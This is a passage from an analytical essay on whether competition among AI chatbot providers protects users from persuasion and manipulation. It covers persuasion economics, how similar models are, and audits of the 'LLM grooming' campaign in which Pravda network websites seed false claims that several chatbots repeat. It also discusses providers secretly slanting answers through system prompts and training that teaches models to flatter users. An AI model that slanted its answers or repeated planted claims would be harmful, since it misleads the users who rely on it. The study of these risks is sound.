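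Baker's argument fits the present evidence fairly well because it doesn't require proof that a provider has manipulated anyone, only that the power to persuade is real. The experiments therefore matter even to someone who accepts Baker's principle, since it would be harmless for one company to hold all chatbot conversations if they changed no minds. Switching is also easier than it was with the media Baker wrote about. A ChatGPT user can open Gemini in a few seconds, while readers in a town with one newspaper had no alternative. But people switch when they are dissatisfied, and a slant they don't notice is unlikely to make them dissatisfied.

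Baker valued separate ownership for its own sake, and saw no objection if independent owners freely arrived at the same view. This mostly fits with the earlier arithmetic, in which five providers that all slanted their answers the same way were no better than one, because independent owners are unlikely to all do that. Suppose each owner independently has a 5% chance of deciding to slant the answers before the vote on the tax. With one provider, there is a 5% chance that every chatbot user in the town gets slanted answers. With five equal providers, that chance falls to about one in three million.

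If each resident uses one chatbot, separate ownership doesn't change the average resident's 5% chance of meeting a slanted answer. The chance that at least one provider slants its answers even rises, from 5% to about 23%. Separate ownership does prevent everybody from getting the same slant at once, which is the case most likely to change the result. But this holds only if the owners decide independently. If all five own data centres, they have the same reason to oppose the tax, and the chance that all of them slant their answers could be nearly as high as it was for the monopolist.

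## When does competition between persuaders protect the listener?

Independent owners are unlikely to all slant their chatbots' answers the same way, but several may slant them in different ways. The third premise is that rival slants do less harm than a single one, because they either dilute or check one another. Dilution can protect a population even if each person uses only one chatbot. Checking protects an individual who hears from rivals, and it requires much more of that person.

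### How far opposite pushes cancel out

Suppose every provider slants its answers about the data-centre tax, and each slanted chatbot moves its users' support for the tax by d points on a scale of 0 to 100. Each provider is equally likely to push for the tax or against it. Let sᵢ be provider i's share of the users, and let xᵢ be +1 if that provider pushes for the tax and −1 if it pushes against. The average shift across the town is then

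net shift = d × (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ).

Over many votes this averages zero, since pushes in either direction are equally likely. For any single vote, what matters is how far from zero the shift typically falls, which is its standard deviation. To find it, square the sum in brackets and take the average. Each provider's term multiplied by itself gives sᵢ², because xᵢ² is always 1, and these squares add up to the concentration index H. Each provider's term multiplied by another's gives sᵢsⱼ times the average of xᵢxⱼ. That average is the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the two providers choose their directions independently and 1 if they always choose the same one. The shares add up to 1, so the products for different providers add up to 1 − H. The average square is therefore d² × (H + ρ(1 − H)), and its square root is

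typical net shift = d × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)H).

The table uses a push of 2 points, near the low end of what Lin and colleagues measured in the American presidential race. The correlation of 0.6 is only an example.

| Market | H | Typical net shift, ρ = 0 | Typical net shift, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ChatGPT's share of sessions as Graphite estimates it | about 0.65 | 1.61 | 1.85 |
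| Four providers with 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% | 0.42 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| Market shares as Sensor Tower estimates them | about 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| Ten equal providers | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| An unlimited number of small providers | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |

Dilution works well if the providers choose independently. Ten equal providers cut the typical shift by more than two thirds, and the town as a whole moves by more than a point in only about one vote in nine. Small rivals of a dominant provider help much less. The market with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 has four providers, but its H is the same as that of a market with 2.4 equal providers.

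Correlation matters even more than concentration. At ρ = 0.6, replacing a monopoly with ten equal providers removes only a fifth of the typical shift, and adding more providers could remove at most another 0.05 points. A regulator who broke up the largest provider would achieve little if the successors trained their models the same way. Researchers have to measure how closely real models resemble one another.

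Dilution still does nothing for individual users, each of whom moves by the full 2 points in every row of the table.

The calculation also assumes that nobody could predict the direction of the push. If all the providers have the same reason to oppose the tax, adding providers doesn't dilute the push they share. Suppose each one independently has an 80% chance of pushing against the tax. The town then moves 1.2 points against it on average, whether it has one provider or a thousand. A single provider would push for the tax in one vote out of five, but a thousand small providers would move the town almost exactly 1.2 points against it every time, so the shared bias would have a more consistent effect.

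### A judge who cannot be fooled

A listener who hears only one side provides a baseline for judging what checking could add. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes such a listener, made as hard to fool as possible. She is a judge who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and she knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and how the prosecutor chose to investigate. The prosecutor cannot lie about the results or hide them.

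Before the investigation, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. She convicts if the chance reaches 50%. With no evidence she would acquit everyone, and with complete evidence she would convict the 30% who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better by ordering a less thorough investigation. In a group of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and it clears the remaining 40. When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

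The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so 70 of her verdicts are right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Probability theory limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's later beliefs average out to her original belief. Here she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages 30%. Making her 90% sure in some cases would reduce the number of convictions, because 50% is enough to convict and the average must stay at 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can generally gain from this kind of persuasion if the listener would not already do what the persuader wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not change her decision.

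By the earlier definitions this is persuasion, not manipulation, because the judge knows the prosecutor's aim and can weigh everything the prosecutor tells her. But the prosecutor still influences her by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, so openness and perfect reasoning don't fully protect a listener who depends on one source. A chatbot similarly selects which pages to search before it answers, and its provider could use that selection to influence users without a single false statement.

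### A defence lawyer and a second prosecutor

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica add a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction. Either side can order any investigation at no cost, including one that builds on the other side's. The only stable outcome is then full disclosure, so the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else.

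The 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's investigation left at exactly a 50% chance of guilt illustrate why nothing less is stable. The defence can order a further test that proves one of them guilty. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty and 30 innocent, so the chance of guilt falls just below 50% and the judge, who would have convicted all 60, acquits these 59. The prosecutor can then order a test that clears one innocent defendant, which leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent, and the judge convicts all 58. Whenever the judge remains uncertain, one side can gain by telling her a little more. In the formal model both sides choose at the same time, but the same reasoning rules out every outcome in which she is still unsure.

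The judge learns everything because the two lawyers want opposite things and each can fill in what the other leaves out. This doesn't require either lawyer to be honest by nature or to care about the truth.

If a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer, the listener loses this protection. Neither prosecutor has any reason to reveal more than it takes to get 60 convictions, so the original outcome remains stable. Full disclosure is technically stable too, because once one prosecutor has revealed everything, the other can't hide anything. But both prefer the outcome with 60 convictions, and Gentzkow and Kamenica call full disclosure in such cases a "seemingly unappealing prediction". A hundred prosecutors would protect the listener no better than two. The number of persuaders matters much less for the listener than whether they want different things, as was true for the town in the earlier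 calculation.

Most rivals have some interests in common. Gentzkow and Kamenica vary the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only uncertainty is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers still disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn how the CIA interrogates people. If they care enough about that, full disclosure is no longer the only stable outcome. For example, when the weight they give to secrecy is 16 on the paper's scale, the judge may end the trial only 75% sure that the interrogation was legal. She still learns more from their competition than she would if they could agree on what to reveal, because they would then reveal nothing.

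AI providers could be in the same position on some questions. Two companies may disagree about immigration or taxes, and so expose each other's slant on those subjects, while both would prefer that users hear little about the case for regulating AI companies. Many providers might also share an interest in how data centres are taxed.

### When competition makes persuaders say less

The trial is a favourable case because either lawyer can investigate anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example in which two drug companies are more limited. Each company must either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them.

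| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A reveals | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Company A sells more by staying silent whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. Patients therefore learn nothing, and the cautious half don't buy. If the two companies colluded, they would both reveal everything and sell more, so competition makes the patients worse off. The problem would disappear if each company could test the other's drug, because each would gladly publish its rival's failures.

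The paper's main result is that competition is guaranteed not to leave the listener less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, only under a condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica call Blackwell-connectedness. Whatever the others have revealed, each persuader must be able, acting alone, to give the listener any fuller information that all of them could have provided together. If only one persuader can reveal some of the facts, the guarantee fails, although competition may still help in a particular case.

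Chatbots probably meet this condition better on public facts than on their providers' own conduct. Any chatbot with a search tool can find the town's cost estimate, so a rival can supply what the first one left out. A provider's system prompt is more like a drug that only its maker can test, because rivals can question the chatbot and publish its odd answers but can't read the prompt itself.

Adding persuaders is safe only under the stricter condition that all of them have access to the same evidence. Otherwise, the existing persuaders may respond to a newcomer by saying less, and the listener can end up learning less. The order of speaking also matters, because persuaders who take turns may all withhold something they would like to reveal, each fearing that a rival would answer with something worse for them.

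The theory also assumes that the listener can take in any amount of information without effort, so a persuader can at worst add nothing and can't keep the listener from hearing another. That assumption is hard to accept for AI, which beat elite debaters by writing more and faster. A tired resident who reads dozens of claims against the tax from one chatbot may never reach the two sentences in which another mentions the cost estimate. McKenna's worry about quantity therefore applies to checking as well as to persuasion.

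The number of rivals needed depends on the kind of rivalry. Two opposed lawyers were enough in the trial. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, studied persuaders who each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal to win one customer. Each reveals more as the number of competitors rises, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many competitors. Companies that are mainly promoting their own products are closer to this case than to the trial, so a handful of chatbots competing for subscribers may not reveal the whole truth about any of them.

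### Models with mixed motives

A chatbot's provider is seldom as single-minded as a prosecutor, since it usually wants to give useful answers but has other aims too. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user could get the benefit of a perfectly loyal model by using several models from providers with such mixed aims.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatments. Each model is meant to help patients recover, but also to get the doctor to prescribe the drugs of the company that paid for it. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each model adds 3 points to the medical value of its sponsor's drug. Averaged over the three models, every drug gets a bonus of 1 point. Because the bonus is equal, it doesn't favour any drug, so for a choice among these drugs, the average of the models' aims matches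 the doctor's own aim.

Collina and colleagues require only that some average of this kind exists. The weights may be unequal, but none may be negative. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the models' aims, and the user's aims must lie in it or close to it. The remaining gap, ε, is the largest error that the best average makes on any combination of the user's choice and the facts. Adding a model never shrinks this set, so the condition becomes easier to meet as models with different aims enter the market.

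It fails where the models share a bias. Suppose the doctor could also recommend rest, which no company sells. The average model gives each drug a bonus of 1 point and gives rest none. No other set of weights removes this gap, because no model is biased towards rest over a drug. The smallest possible ε is half a point, reached by shifting the whole scale so that the average overrates drugs by half a point and underrates rest by the same amount.

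By the first theorem, the user does at most 2ε worse in any stable outcome than with a perfectly loyal model. In the example, the doctor could lose up to 1 point, as one would expect if the models together recommend a drug whenever rest is better by less than a point. The theorem applies when a loyal model could tell the user which choice is best.

In the proof, "stable" means a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider could do better for itself by changing only its own model. Any provider could make its model behave as a perfectly loyal one would, and the doctor would then learn and choose the best treatment, whichever provider had made the change. Since the present outcome is stable, no provider prefers that result, so it can't score higher than the present outcome on any weighted average of the providers' aims. One of those averages is almost the same as the doctor's own aims, so the doctor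 cannot be much worse off now than with a loyal model. The approximation can be wrong by up to ε for each of the two outcomes compared, so the bound is 2ε.

This argument is more useful to a pluralist than the trial was, because it allows for rivals who agree about many things. It also specifies the kind of diversity needed, in which the models' biases offset one another on the particular question the user is asking. Ten models with different political outlooks would not help the doctor if they were all biased toward drugs over rest.

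Collina and colleagues also consider biases that arise by accident. If every provider tries to serve the user's real interests but makes its own random errors, the average of many models will be close to those interests. By their formula, with ten possible choices and ten possible states of the world, about 415 models are enough to get within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 95% confidence. This is a cautious bound and fewer might be enough, but 415 is far more than the handful of leading chatbots. The formula also requires the errors to be independent, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the providers share.

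The experiments tested whether the condition is realistic. In one, the researchers told a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's values. They then reworded the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect models. The best weighted average of these models had an error about 52% lower than the best single model's. In a second experiment, the target was real viewers' average ratings of films, and the improvement was about 71%. Simple averages did badly, and for films they were worse than the best single model. The researchers also compared nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of individual respondents. A weighted combination of the models matched the respondents better than any one model did.

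These results are encouraging because they show that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its components. But they measure the average error over many questions, while the theorem depends on the largest error on any single question. A provider that wanted to influence one vote would distort only its answer about that vote and leave the other 999 answers alone, so the average error would barely change.

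A final set of experiments calculated the stable outcomes of small artificial markets with up to six models. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts and often did better. In most cases, adding a second model brought a significant gain. If that holds outside these small examples, competition can begin to help with only two providers, so long as the second provider's aims differ in the right way.

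### What the user has to know and do

Both the theorem and the trial depend on an unusually capable listener. Collina and colleagues assume that their listener, Alice, knows how each model will respond in any conversation, questions all of them in the best possible way, and draws the correct conclusion from everything they tell her. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that the stable outcomes are very hard to compute, so companies may not reach them.

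One version relaxes some of these assumptions. Alice reports what she currently believes, and she chooses better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. She still does nearly as well as with a loyal model if the market meets the same condition, although the guarantee has extra error terms and requires that her information and the models' information largely overlap. This version still assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly.

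In a more practical version, Alice evaluates all the models in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best. She gets the same guarantee, to within 2ε, with fewer assumptions about what a loyal model could teach her. A provider that dislikes the advice she now gets can win her over only by offering advice that is better for her. Users therefore don't need to consult several chatbots, provided that somebody has compared them well. A hospital could come fairly close to this by testing five systems on past cases before signing a contract, but someone who uses a chatbot because it came with their phone hasn't made that comparison.

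Using several models also protects people less if the providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with another trial, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and each lawyer assumes that the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence designs an investigation that clears all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones. The judge hears both sides and still gets a third of her verdicts wrong, although the lawyers' aims add up exactly to her own. The lawyers would disclose everything only if each expected the judge to hear the other's evidence and planned for it. If most people use one chatbot, providers have little reason to design their answers for the few who compare. Those few may get two answers that are still incomplete when combined.

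The most serious gap concerns secrecy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ordered, and Alice knows what kind of model each provider has released. These assumptions exclude the central case of manipulation, in which a provider secretly adds an instruction and deletes it after the vote. Alice could learn something from a model's past answers, as Collina and colleagues suggest, but they are a poor guide if the provider can change the model's answers within hours, as Grok's owner did.

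So the theory supports a claim about persuasion more strongly than a claim about manipulation. Where people can see roughly what each provider is doing, competition can stop providers from gaining an advantage by presenting evidence selectively. Competition may also help expose secret conduct, since a provider gains from publishing a rival's hidden slant, but it has to find the slant first. Published system prompts and outside audits would bring conditions closer to what the theory assumes, so they would complement competition rather than replace it.

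### When people prefer to hear that they are right

The discussion so far has assumed that the listener wants the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, drop that assumption and reach a much less hopeful conclusion. In their model, newspapers have no political aims, but they slant the news because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

Slanting in this sense means selecting details without inventing any. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two newspapers covering a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without making any false statements. One writes about fears of a recession, gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other writes that a recovery may be near, gives the small increase but not the rate, and quotes an optimistic strategist from an investment bank.

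Let d be the true figure, b the figure that the reader already believes, and s the slant that the newspaper adds, so that the reported figure is n = d + s. The reader's satisfaction is

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P,

where u is the basic value of the news and P is the price. The number χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant as such, and φ measures how much the reader dislikes news that conflicts with b. Choosing s to make satisfaction as large as possible gives

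s = (b − d) × φ / (χ + φ).

The most pleasing report is therefore between the truth and the reader's belief. If the data suggest that the tax would eliminate 20 jobs in the town, readers believe it would eliminate 100, and the two dislikes are equally strong, the newspaper reports 60.

The effect of a second newspaper depends on the readers. If they all believe that 100 jobs were lost, the newcomer also reports 60, because any other figure would please its customers less. The two papers then compete on price, so readers pay less for the same slant, and someone who buys both papers finds the same figure in each.

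In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition makes each newspaper more extreme if readers disagree with one another. Two papers that printed the same thing could compete only by cutting prices, so each moves towards one end of the range of opinion and gains readers who wouldn't enjoy the other. The average reader takes one paper and gets a stronger slant than without competition. Only a "conscientious reader", who follows several sources, benefits, because opposite slants tend to offset each other. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does. Readers who care only about information don't need competition, since a monopolist wouldn't slant the news for them either.

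Part of this result may not carry over to chatbots. The newspapers take positions further apart to avoid a price war, and that motive is weaker when most users pay nothing. But chatbot users probably want agreement just as much as newspaper readers do, and training that rewards users' approval could teach a model to agree with them even if nobody planned it.

Chatbots make the problem worse than newspapers do because they can tailor their answers to each user. A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, so it takes at least two newspapers to flatter two camps. A chatbot that remembers its users can tell one resident that the tax will eliminate 60 jobs and tell the neighbour, who likes the tax, that it will eliminate none. A single provider could then divide the town, and extra providers would do little to reunite it. Even a conscientious reader who consults five chatbots might get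 five similar answers if each is tailored to please that reader, though the chatbots' owners are independent and their answers to other people differ widely. Earlier experiments found that personal information adds little to a model's power to change minds, but pleasing someone is a different aim and may require only a hint of what that person already thinks.

Some economists think competition can do more to counter flattery. Gentzkow and Shapiro start from a similar observation, that people judge a news source to be of higher quality when its reports match what they already expected. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for accuracy, even though everybody may end up worse off. But customers in this model want accurate news, so a source can lose its reputation when the facts come out. They predict less bias where people receive independent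 evidence of what happened, and find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce it further.

The two models rest on different assumptions about what people want from the news, and each is probably right about some people and some questions. People soon find out tomorrow's weather or a football result, so if a chatbot told them what they wanted to hear about either, they would quickly see that a rival was more accurate. But if the town votes on the data-centre tax in three weeks, nobody will know for years how many jobs were lost because of the tax, and even then people will argue about what would have happened without it.

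## Are the many models really different from one another?

Rival models can dilute or check one another's influence only if they differ. Dozens of companies offer chatbots, but they train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, and some use a rival model's answers as training data. Only a handful of these models could be independent of one another.

### Why models might resemble one another

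Developers want as much good text as they can get, so they all draw on the same public web. If a wrong figure for job losses appears on hundreds of pages and the correction on two, any model trained on those pages will probably repeat the wrong figure. The web also contains more and more chatbot text, so a model can pick up a rival's phrases without its developer intending it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mention shared data and this kind of contamination as possible causes of the similarity they measured between models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They couldn't test either, because many companies keep their training details secret.

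Some models share more than training data. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies start from another company's open-weight model and add their own post-training. Two chatbots with different names and owners can therefore be built on the same model. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of copying them, but Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. Someone who checks an American chatbot against a Chinese one could be comparing two versions of one model. The company adapting a model can change its tone and what it refuses to do fairly quickly, but most of the model's knowledge, and most of the gaps in that knowledge, come from the original.

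Post-training may also make separately built models more alike. Developers often use a reward model, software that scores answers during training in place of a human judge. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and found that people often rated quite different answers about equally highly. In those cases, the scores of leading reward models matched human ratings less well. Jiang and colleagues think that a reward model tends to score one of several equally good answers above the others, and that training then pushes the chatbot towards that answer. If several companies' reward models favour the same answers, their chatbots will become more alike without anyone having planned it. But companies also use post-training to give their models different values, so it could either increase or reduce diversity.

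In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company might send a rival's chatbot a million questions and train its own model on the answers. The new model can pick up the old one's phrases and mistakes along with its skills. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

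That disagreement is about how good the Chinese models are, and resolving it would not show how independent they are. A model could get most of its mathematical skill from a rival's model but none of its political leanings, or get little of its skill that way and still repeat the arguments that model produces most often. Distillation is also awkward for pluralists because, by helping weaker companies catch up, it can make the market less concentrated while making the models more alike.

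### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They found 26,070 such requests in records of real conversations with a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how close the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1.

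The study tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim phone cases, both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

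*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing a similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests, which makes 0.8 look close to copying. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they will score fairly high even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. The lowest averages that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about what answers with different ideas would score, and only the higher ones suggest convergence.

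The criticism reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. When Jiang and colleagues compared repeated answers from the same model, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Only 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs scored that high. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found about as much repetition within each model as the original study had. When they asked these models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river.

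Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. To show that models are unusually repetitive, researchers need to know how varied human answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to measure this, but suspected that language models had written most of their human participants' answers. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which different models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than different people's answers were.

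Some of the similarity between models is only their default behavior. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid clichés or the answer most models would give, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. So the models can produce less common ideas, but a person who asks a plain question mostly gets the usual one.

It does no harm when ten chatbots all compare time to a river, but similar answers matter for manipulation when they narrow McKenna's marketplace of arguments. If a resident asks ten chatbots for the case against the data-centre tax and all ten give the same three arguments, a fourth may drop out of the town's debate, although nobody wanted to suppress it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test political arguments, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

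The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that users of a single chatbot could also converge, because it may lead similar people to similar conclusions. The repetition within each model makes her conjecture more plausible, but the experiments measured what the models wrote, not what readers came to believe. If Schneider is right, one widely used chatbot could narrow the range of opinion in a group even if its provider had no slant.

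### Shared mistakes

Two models may both answer a question correctly even if they are entirely independent, since there is only one right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

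On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would have picked the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and a shared architecture about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance, so separate ownership removed only a small part of the similarity.

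More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and others independently found the same pattern with another measure. Both studies are older than the current leading models. If the pattern has continued, today's most widely used models make fewer mistakes than those of 2025 but share a larger proportion of them.

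The random-choice baseline is also flawed because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Question writers try to make some wrong options plausible, so students who had never met would also tend to pick the same ones. Errors in the answer key could have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and the leaderboard would count it as a shared mistake. That might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but it is less likely to explain the results from the third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers compared these ratings with their own and found that the models tended to depart from human judgement in the same direction.

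Kim and colleagues used those ratings to simulate a job market, which gives a better sense of how many independent opinions a set of models contains. Twenty employers offered the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer had ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of them would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the proportion that five or six employers choosing at random would have excluded. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job. Still, an applicant rejected by five of these employers had much less reason to try the other fifteen than if the employers had chosen independently.

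Shared mistakes also make one model less reliable as a check on another. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others' answers. It accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A resident who asks a second chatbot whether the first one's answer is right could run into the same problem.

### How one source can reach many chatbots

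These mistakes were presumably accidents, but someone could exploit the same similarity to plant a false claim in many chatbots at once. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages, may be an attempt at this. According to the French agency Viginum, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them, and one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models instead, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

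NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how well this worked. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), its analysts put 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots. They presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it, and the rest did neither. All ten chatbots repeated at least one claim. For example, six gave reasons why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, although he had not banned it.

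Later audits reached very different figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study that put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a much larger audit, in which software generated the questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover.

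| Audit | Questions | Answers | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, some broad and some very specific | 416 from four chatbots | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 generated questions | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from two models | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |

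The audits differ in what they count as repeating a claim, and GDI includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. But the choice of questions probably explains most of the range. People who ask ordinary questions about Ukraine rarely get Kremlin propaganda, so NewsGuard's 33% is a poor guide to what they see. Chatbots are more likely to cite propaganda when they search for a subject that only propagandists have written about, which researchers call a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from very specific prompts, and attributed them to gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful grooming.

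Whether Russia planned the effect matters less for pluralism than the fact that several chatbots repeated the same claims. The researchers who favour the data-void explanation noticed that different chatbots tended to fail on the same prompts. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) report a similar case, which began with faked videos of rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months after fact-checkers had exposed the videos, the journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him. The chatbots confidently said yes in 11 of 24 answers, and the journalists could find no such criticism by a singer Claude had named.

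Data voids are only part of the explanation. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) draws on 18,263 answers collected from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where better ones were available. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but seldom mentioned that a source belonged to a state. Hostile citations did not increase before the vote, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources.

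In the data-centre vote, the trade association could influence chatbots' answers without owning a chatbot or bribing a provider. A local tax is close to an ideal data void, because perhaps two journalists have written about it. If the association publishes fifty web pages with an inflated figure for job losses, every chatbot with a search tool may find them. A slant in a source that every provider relies on can reach all the town's chatbot users, however many owners the chatbots have.

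A common source can also make people too confident if they don't know about it. Suppose a resident thinks the association's figure is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a chatbot confirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. After one chatbot confirms the figure, the resident should be 75% sure of it. If three chatbots that make independent mistakes all confirm it, the resident should be 96% sure. But if the three draw on the same pages and always give the same answer, the second and third confirmations add no evidence, and the resident should still be only 75% sure.

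Providers still have some influence over how their models treat the claims they repeat. The two models in GDI's test repeated claims equally often, but Claude disputed or flagged the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Mistral simply said yes in one of its answers. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Someone who had read only Mistral's answer would have learned from Claude's that the claim was unconfirmed. Greene and Shapiro also found differences between models, and the best performer depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events, and ChatGPT rarely gave answers that matched it.

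### Different politics, same facts

The strongest evidence that models differ concerns their values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked popular models to describe many politically important people in all six official UN languages, then assessed whether each description was morally favourable or unfavourable. Models from different parts of the world differed in whom they judged favourably. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into one group with an international focus and one with a domestic focus.

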